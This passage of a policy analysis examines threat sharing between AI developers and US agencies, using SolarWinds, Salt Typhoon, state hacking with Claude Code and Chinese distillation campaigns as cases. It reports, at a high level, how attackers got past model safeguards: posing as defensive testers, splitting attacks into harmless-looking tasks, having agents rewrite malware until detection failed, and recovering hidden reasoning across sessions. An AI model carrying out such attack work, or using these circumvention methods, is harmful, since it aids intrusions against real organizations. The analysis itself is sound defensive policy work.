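In October the administration put a new group, the Super Intelligence Force, above many of these efforts. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads it along with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and the government's role, so its report should arrive around the beginning of February 2027. It must also review how agencies learn of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other failures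 of AI systems, and recommend better ways to respond, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026).

Clayton's position is the most promising part of the arrangement for threat sharing, because he oversees the intelligence agencies and could order them to look for threats to AI developers and write versions of their findings that uncleared staff can read. The weakest part is the absence of CISA, reported by Geller, because CISA has the contacts with utilities, hospitals and local governments. CISA may still contribute through its parent department, DHS. Notizie.it's *Super Intelligence Force*, an Italian news report, listed DHS among the departments that would work closely with the group. The same report described the 120 days as an initial term, after which White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles could extend the group or give its work to another body. Companies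 may be slow to build a reporting system around a group that could close in February.

AI companies can ban hackers from their services but rely on the government to arrest them. The Justice Department has created a companion group to pursue people who misuse advanced AI, including foreign state actors. It coordinates criminal and civil cases across the department and serves as the main contact with Clayton's group, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. In June the president had already told prosecutors to prioritize hackers who use AI.

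The Justice Department group dates only from October 13, so it has no public record yet. State hackers are hard to prosecute because they can usually stay in a country that won't extradite them. The June priority covers only attackers who use AI, so it would not cover a spy who steals an AI developer's model weights with ordinary malware, although hacking laws would still apply.

The government's power to punish companies can also discourage them from sharing information. The FBI and the Antitrust Division both have seats on the Justice Department's group, which will advise prosecutors on how to judge companies' compliance programs and will press developers to maintain internal safeguards. The FTC chairman, who helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, enforces consumer protection and antitrust law. A developer that discovers a break-in might want the FBI's help immediately but worry about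 how the other officials will judge its report months later. The 2015 sharing law limits how regulators may use threat indicators, but a full account of a break-in contains much more than indicators. The Super Intelligence Force could ease this worry by recommending a separate contact for voluntary warnings, with a written rule about which officials can see them.

### Who would warn a developer

An AI-ISAC serving both developers and infrastructure operators would have several jobs, and the channels in place by early December 2026 cover some of them much better than others.

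| Job | Existing channel | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Spread news of software flaws that AI finds | Gold Eagle | Dedicated funding and public results |
| Tell officials what new models can do | CAISI's agreements; early access under the June order | Developers that don't take part |
| Report attacks on AI systems in use | JCDC's playbook | A promised response and enough staff |
| Tell operators about hackers who misuse a model | JCDC, case by case | A regular route from developers' account records to each sector |
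| Warn developers of attacks on themselves | Possibly the NSA's AI Security Center | A public process, and a way to reach smaller labs |

A government partner matters most for the last job, because that job depends on knowledge of foreign hackers' plans. The published instructions are also vaguest about it. The opening of Executive Order 14409 includes a policy of protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but none of the tasks that follow directs an agency to warn developers.

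A second directive, National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, came closer. President Trump signed it on June 5, and it tells the defense and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to help industry secure data centers and advanced AI. The NSA is to work through its AI Security Center. The Congressional Research Service thought this help could include information sharing, joint testing and technical support. That is a reasonable basis for a warning service, but the agencies are free to spend their time on data center standards instead.

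Suppose the NSA learns that a foreign intelligence service has an AI lab engineer's password. Officials could call the lab, and the FBI does notify individual companies of threats it discovers. One call may be enough to protect that lab, but the same service may be trying similar passwords at five others. Someone then has to decide whether to warn them, remove details that would expose the source, and quickly find the right person at each company. If the Forum had an agreement with the NSA, it could pass the warning to its six members within minutes, though xAI and the newer labs would need separate calls.

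The AI Security Center could do this without a full AI-ISAC. It could publish a contact for every American frontier developer, promise unclassified versions of urgent warnings within a day, and let the Forum and the IT-ISAC distribute them. Companies would still want to know whether the service was worth their analysts' time. The NSA could find out the way Carnegie Mellon did, by recording after each warning whether the developer already had the information.

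## What sharing achieves against state attackers

A warning prevents a breach only if it reaches the next target before the attacker does and the attacker reuses something from an earlier attack, such as a server, a flaw in common software or a trick for fooling a model. A state can afford new tools for each target, so the value of sharing depends largely on how often the state reuses old ones.

### Reuse and timing

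Suppose a state group attacks six AI developers in turn. Each has a 0.2 chance of detecting and stopping the attack by itself, and any developer that does so immediately warns the others. (These numbers are invented.) Without warnings, each attack succeeds with probability 0.8, so the expected number of breaches is 6 × 0.8 = 4.8.

Let *u* be the chance that a warning, if one exists, stops an attack that the target would otherwise have missed. A developer in position *k* has *k* − 1 others ahead of it. They all miss the attack with probability 0.8^(*k*−1), so the chance that at least one has sent a warning is 1 − 0.8^(*k*−1). Sharing saves developer *k* if it would have missed the attack, a warning exists and the warning works. The probability of all three is 0.8 × (1 − 0.8^(*k*−1)) × *u*.

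| Order of attack | Chance that a warning exists | Chance of a breach if *u* = 0.9 | Chance of a breach if *u* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Expected breaches | | 3.1 | 4.6 |

The chances in the second column add up to 2.31. Multiplying this sum by 0.8*u* gives the expected number of breaches prevented, 1.85*u*, which leaves an expected 4.8 − 1.85*u* breaches. The calculation assumes that the developers' chances of detection are independent and that a second warning adds nothing to the first.

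Several things have to go right for *u* to be high. If the attacker reuses something 90% of the time, the warning arrives in time in 60% of those cases, and the recipient acts on it in 70% of those, *u* is only about 0.38. Sharing would then prevent 0.7 breaches out of 4.8.

Even a perfect warning leaves almost three expected breaches, because a developer has to detect the attack first, and there is a 26% chance that none of the six does. If each developer doubled its own chance of detection to 0.4, the expected number of breaches would fall from 3.1 to 1.6 at *u* = 0.9, and from 4.6 to 3.4 at *u* = 0.1. Against an attacker who reuses little, better detection at each company therefore prevents far more breaches than sharing, which prevents only about 0.2.

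An attacker can also defeat warnings by moving quickly. If the group attacks all six developers at once, no warning arrives in time and the expected number of breaches is 4.8, whatever *u* is. If it attacks three at once and the other three a week later, only the second three can benefit. The expected number of breaches prevented falls to 1.17*u*, leaving 3.7 breaches at *u* = 0.9. The model ignores how long breaches last, and a late warning could still help a developer find an intruder before it finishes copying the model weights.

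### SolarWinds

In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service spied on American agencies and companies through Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds. The hackers hid a back door in updates that SolarWinds began distributing that March, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. The hackers then chose which customers to explore further. The White House later said those compromised included nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

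FireEye, a security company that was itself a victim, uncovered the operation in December after its staff noticed an unfamiliar device registered to an employee's account. FireEye told SolarWinds and published its findings and detection rules on December 13. The same day, CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect Orion. Within days, Microsoft and other companies took control of the web domain that the back door contacted.

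The hackers had used the same back door everywhere, so FireEye's warning helped every Orion customer. But Microsoft found that for the victims they cared about, the hackers had prepared separate malware for each machine, with different file names and server addresses. A list of those files from one victim would have been of little use to another.

The warning also came about nine months after the first infected updates. Others had seen signs of trouble before FireEye did. Wired reported in 2023 that the Justice Department had noticed strange traffic from a server running Orion in May 2020, and that the security companies Volexity and Palo Alto Networks had both found signs of the hackers later that year. SolarWinds heard about some of this but did not find the back door. An analyst who had seen all these reports together might have suspected Orion months earlier. This is probably the best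 argument for a central body in the SolarWinds case, though it relies on hindsight, since the analyst would also have had reports about many other products.

AI developers also share suppliers, including cloud services, chip software and free programming libraries. A state that compromises one supplier can reach several developers with little extra effort, but one detection can then expose the whole operation.

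### Salt Typhoon

The telecommunications industry had had an ISAC for more than two decades when Salt Typhoon, a hacking group the US government links to China, broke into the industry's networks. By the end of 2024, the White House had counted at least nine American companies among the victims. The hackers collected call records, listened to some senior political figures' calls, and reached systems the companies use for court-ordered wiretaps.

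Easterly wrote in January 2025 that CISA's staff had seen the same hackers on federal networks before anyone understood that telecommunications companies were also targets. She said these sightings and tips from companies helped investigators uncover the wider campaign. The public accounts don't credit the industry's ISAC with the discovery. T-Mobile said it had stopped hackers who came in through another provider's network, and that it had shared what it learned with the government and other companies.

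The group's methods should have suited sharing well. In August 2025, American agencies and partners in 12 other countries reported that the hackers had succeeded using publicly known flaws in routers and similar equipment, and that the agencies had seen no use of previously unknown ones. The hackers were reusing methods that defenders could have blocked, so the failure may have had less to do with a lack of warnings than with companies that left old equipment unpatched or couldn't see what was happening on it. An ISAC can tell a company which router to fix but has no power to make the company take it offline for the repair.

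The law firm Wiley Rein claims that the 2015 sharing law "enabled a stronger response to Salt Typhoon". It says cooperation between telecommunications companies and the FBI helped contain the hackers in the United States and led to information reaching 80 other countries. Its main evidence is a remark by Brett Leatherman, the head of the FBI's cyber division, who credited the companies with inviting the bureau's technical teams to help.

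Leatherman's remark supports a narrower claim, because letting FBI specialists into a network to remove an intruder is incident response, which a company can do without the 2015 law. In the quoted remark, he doesn't mention the law, which had lapsed two weeks earlier. Legal protection may well have made the companies' lawyers more comfortable during the earlier investigation, but Wiley Rein, which offers to help clients lobby for the law's renewal, gives no example of an exchange that would not have happened without it.

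The law may have helped the response, but neither it nor the ISAC prevented the Salt Typhoon intrusions. It is still unclear which part of the system failed. A federal review board had begun to investigate, but DHS dismissed its members in January 2025, before they could report.

SolarWinds and Salt Typhoon are also a biased sample, because they became famous by succeeding. When a company blocks an address after a warning and nothing happens, it has nothing to announce, and often it can't tell whether the attack would have worked. Intelligence agencies may keep a success secret to protect the source. Sharing could therefore have stopped many state intrusions that nobody has counted in public. But outsiders can't check this, and the disappointing results of the 2011 contractor pilot suggest that private counts can be lower than officials' public claims.

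### State hackers who use Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it calls GTG-1002 was using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to break into other organizations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers had about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of intrusions succeeded. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

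Anthropic spent the next ten days investigating. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations "as appropriate", and worked with the authorities. It also informed unnamed industry partners and improved its systems for detecting this kind of misuse. It has not disclosed whether any partner found the same group or whether a warning stopped an intrusion.

Anthropic describes GTG-1002 as a Chinese state-sponsored group, but its report doesn't give the evidence for this or list any addresses or file fingerprints that outsiders could check.

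The campaign was close to the simultaneous case in the model, because the hackers' software examined several targets in parallel. In the report's examples, Claude takes one to four hours to find a flaw and break in, and two to six hours to copy and sort a database. A ten-day investigation is quick compared with SolarWinds, but a target in the same batch would have needed a warning the same day. Organizations that the hackers had already entered could still use a later warning to find and remove the intruders.

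GTG-1002 mostly used free, widely available hacking tools. A warning about these would be hard to act on, because security testers use them too. The hackers' behavior was more distinctive. They told Claude that they worked for security companies doing defensive tests, broke the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own, and sent several requests a second for long periods. OpenAI or Google could look for the same behavior on their own services. Anthropic expected the pattern to appear with other frontier models, but it could see only what the hackers did with Claude, so it would need the other developers to tell it whether the group was using their models as well.

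A later case shows how AI can make shared fingerprints less useful. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes GTG-20006, a group whose methods and targets Anthropic considers consistent with Russian state espionage. Anthropic connects the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the hackers behind SolarWinds. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products recognized its malware, then rewrote it until the products no longer did.

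Against such a group, a shared fingerprint may protect other companies only until the agents finish the next version. But GTG-20006 still habitually abused genuine sign-in pages for cloud email and tampered with hotel Wi-Fi systems to send guests to its own servers. Microsoft had publicly described the Wi-Fi method in July 2026. An agent can rewrite a file much more easily than a group can find another way into a diplomat's phone.

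### The distillation campaigns

Anthropic has published far more numbers about distillation than about espionage. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's September report described larger distillation campaigns.

| Developer | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September | Accounts, where given for the later campaigns |
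|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days | Not given |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July | 5,380 in one proxy network |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not given | Not given |
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million from May to July | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days | 273 in one ten-day operation |
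| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days | More than 1,500 |

These are Anthropic's own counts, and outsiders can't check them. The company also competes with the developers it accuses and has long supported export controls on chips sold to China, a policy that the February post defends.

The evidence of state direction is weak. Anthropic attributed the February campaigns to companies using internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, what other companies had seen. It did not present evidence that Beijing had ordered them. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six companies and judged that they had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The government could have known about the campaigns without paying for or directing them.

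The advisory's dates also conflict. It lists GPT-5, released in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in early 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the mistake is a reason to treat the details with caution.

Anthropic thought one of the Moonshot customers whose requests reached Claude was probably affiliated with China's military, but this doesn't show who ordered the distillation. Distillation could still help state attackers indirectly. Meserole told Congress that it transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards, and that state-linked groups could use the resulting models against the United States.

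### What the joint response has achieved

Distillers reuse accounts and methods. According to Anthropic, some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the same proxy services resell access to several companies. Moonshot and DeepSeek used the same method to recover the reasoning that Claude writes out before it answers. They saved a coded reference to the reasoning, opened a new session and got Claude to turn the reference back into text.

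Cooperation can also help developers notice a campaign in the first place. NSA, CISA and FBI found that the Chinese companies spread their requests across providers so that no single provider would see the whole pattern. If three developers each investigate only groups of 100 or more linked accounts, a distiller that opens 60 at each will escape all three. If the developers compare payment details and link the accounts, they have a group of 180, which is enough to investigate. In the model, this would raise the initial chance of detection, and that chance limits how much warnings can achieve.

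In February, Anthropic reported that it was sending technical indicators to other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. On April 6, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) made public the exchange among the three companies through the Forum, which doubts about antitrust law still limited. The Hindustan Times version of the story added that US officials thought distillation cost American developers billions of dollars in profit a year, but that the three companies had not shown how much Chinese progress depended on it.

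There is no public measurement of what the joint effort achieved. The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in September total about 190 million exchanges, more than ten times the February total. Most of them took place after the companies began sharing information through the Forum, which is a poor sign for deterrence. But Anthropic may have become better at finding distillation, and the total might have been higher without the cooperation.

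Two details from the September report suggest why shared account data had limited effect. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second. The closest thing to a public test of a coordinated takedown is a separate case, involving a platform that gave life-science researchers covert access to Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the proxy networks, and shared its findings with affected AI developers and government authorities. The operator was back within days. The platform wasn't distilling Claude, but it depended on the same kind of resellers.

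A developer's own defenses can also push attackers toward its competitors. Anthropic reported that Zhipu gave up trying to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills because of the model's safeguards. Zhipu switched to an older Claude model and to another American developer's top model. A quick warning would have been especially useful to that developer, since it would have included the attacker's identity, the skill it wanted and the methods it had just tried.

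The largest measured gains have come from individual companies' changes to their own models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on October 12, estimated that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by 90 to 99 percent. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the methods include keeping reasoning from moving between accounts, a two-stage filter that blocks attempts to extract it, and charges for blocked requests. The estimate covers Claude's reasoning, and Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* noted that it rests on internal evaluations. Anthropic doesn't know how long the defenses will hold.

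OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports a similar improvement. In an internal test, automated attackers tried to recover reasoning that a model had produced for an earlier prompt. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. The test doesn't measure how much data real distillers lost.

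Companies can share these defenses too. A new way of protecting reasoning still works after a distiller has replaced every account, and another developer can adopt it before anyone attacks. The exchange might therefore achieve more by sharing working safeguards than lists of accounts. Neither would stop a company from buying conversations that others have already recorded. Anthropic found that SenseTime had bought such transcripts from data vendors, and Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considered these purchases harder to stop than direct attacks.

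### How much each kind of attacker reuses

The cases suggest a rough ranking of the threats developers face. The ratings below are judgments, since nobody has measured *u* for any of these threats.

| Threat | What attackers reuse | Likely value of a warning to other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Proxy networks, payment methods, prompt templates, extraction tricks | High at first, but accounts are easy to replace |
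| Misuse of models | Cover stories, ways of splitting up tasks, sometimes the same operators | Moderate; higher for developers than for the eventual victims |
| Ordinary intrusion | Known software flaws, phishing methods, servers | Moderate to high if companies patch and search quickly |
| Insider recruitment | Front companies, recruiters' false identities, approaches to staff | Low, and hard to share lawfully |
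| Tailored theft of weights | Perhaps a common supplier, otherwise very little | Very low |

The developers' public cooperation has concentrated on distillation, where attackers reuse the most. Success there would be weak evidence that sharing can prevent theft by a foreign intelligence service. In the model, an exchange could perform well against distillers at *u* = 0.6 and still prevent almost nothing at *u* = 0.05, against a team preparing to steal one company's weights.

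Misuse falls in between partly because account records help other developers more than they help the eventual victims. A victim needs the address of the hackers' server, which the developer may not have if the hackers used its model only to write code.

Insider cases leave fewer technical signs. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying the contents of confidential files on AI chips and data centers into a note-taking app, converting them to PDFs and uploading them to a personal account. Other developers could not have used that information in their firewalls. A warning about a fake recruiter contacting engineers at several companies would be more useful. But telling competitors that a named employee is suspected of disloyalty could ruin an innocent person's career and expose the company to a lawsuit, so most such warnings should probably go through the FBI.

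How much sharing helps protect model weights depends on whether the thieves reuse anything between developers. A team at the top of RAND's scale may reuse nothing. But if it enters through a program that every developer runs, one discovery could protect the rest, as it did for Orion's customers. Developers would benefit from telling one another before an attack which critical suppliers they share, so that they know whom to warn. They would need to guard that list carefully, because a spy could use it to decide which suppliers to attack first.

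### The sharing channel as a target

A state that can read a sharing channel learns which of its tools defenders have found. It can abandon those tools and keep using the others. If this lowered *u* from 0.9 to 0.1 in the six-developer example, sharing would prevent about 0.2 breaches instead of 1.7, and members might go on taking a lack of reports as a sign of safety. The channel could also contain things worth stealing, such as working jailbreaks, unpatched flaws and descriptions of unreleased models.

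Attackers have already breached DHS systems. The Associated Press reported in 2021 that the SolarWinds hackers had gained access to the email accounts of the acting DHS secretary and of department staff who hunted for foreign threats. In 2024 CISA, a DHS agency, disclosed that a hacker had broken into its system for chemical companies' security plans, although it found no evidence that any data had been taken. A DHS-led AI-ISAC would hold information at least as sensitive.

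An attacker may be able to get shared information by joining the program under a false identity instead of breaking in. In December 2022 the journalist Brian Krebs reported that a criminal had joined InfraGard, the FBI's information-sharing program for infrastructure companies, by posing as a chief executive. The criminal then copied contact details for more than 80,000 members. Genuine members can also leak information. In 2012 Microsoft expelled a Chinese security company from a program that gives partners early details of software flaws, after finding that the company had broken its confidentiality agreement.

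The chance that an attacker compromises at least one member grows with membership. If each member independently has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year, that chance is about 6% for the Forum's six companies and about 96% for a body with 321 members, as many partners as JCDC had in 2024. So a large AI-ISAC should assume that an attacker will eventually see whatever it sends to all members, and send unfixed jailbreaks only to the companies that need them.

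The Forum has not published details of how it secures its exchange. Members could limit the damage from a leak by deleting jailbreaks once everyone has tested them, and by keeping the channel separate from ordinary company email. The sender could also give each member a slightly different copy of a sensitive document, so that a leaked copy can be traced to the member that received it. A developer that suspects an intruder on its own network should make its first report by phone, since the intruder may be reading the security team's messages.
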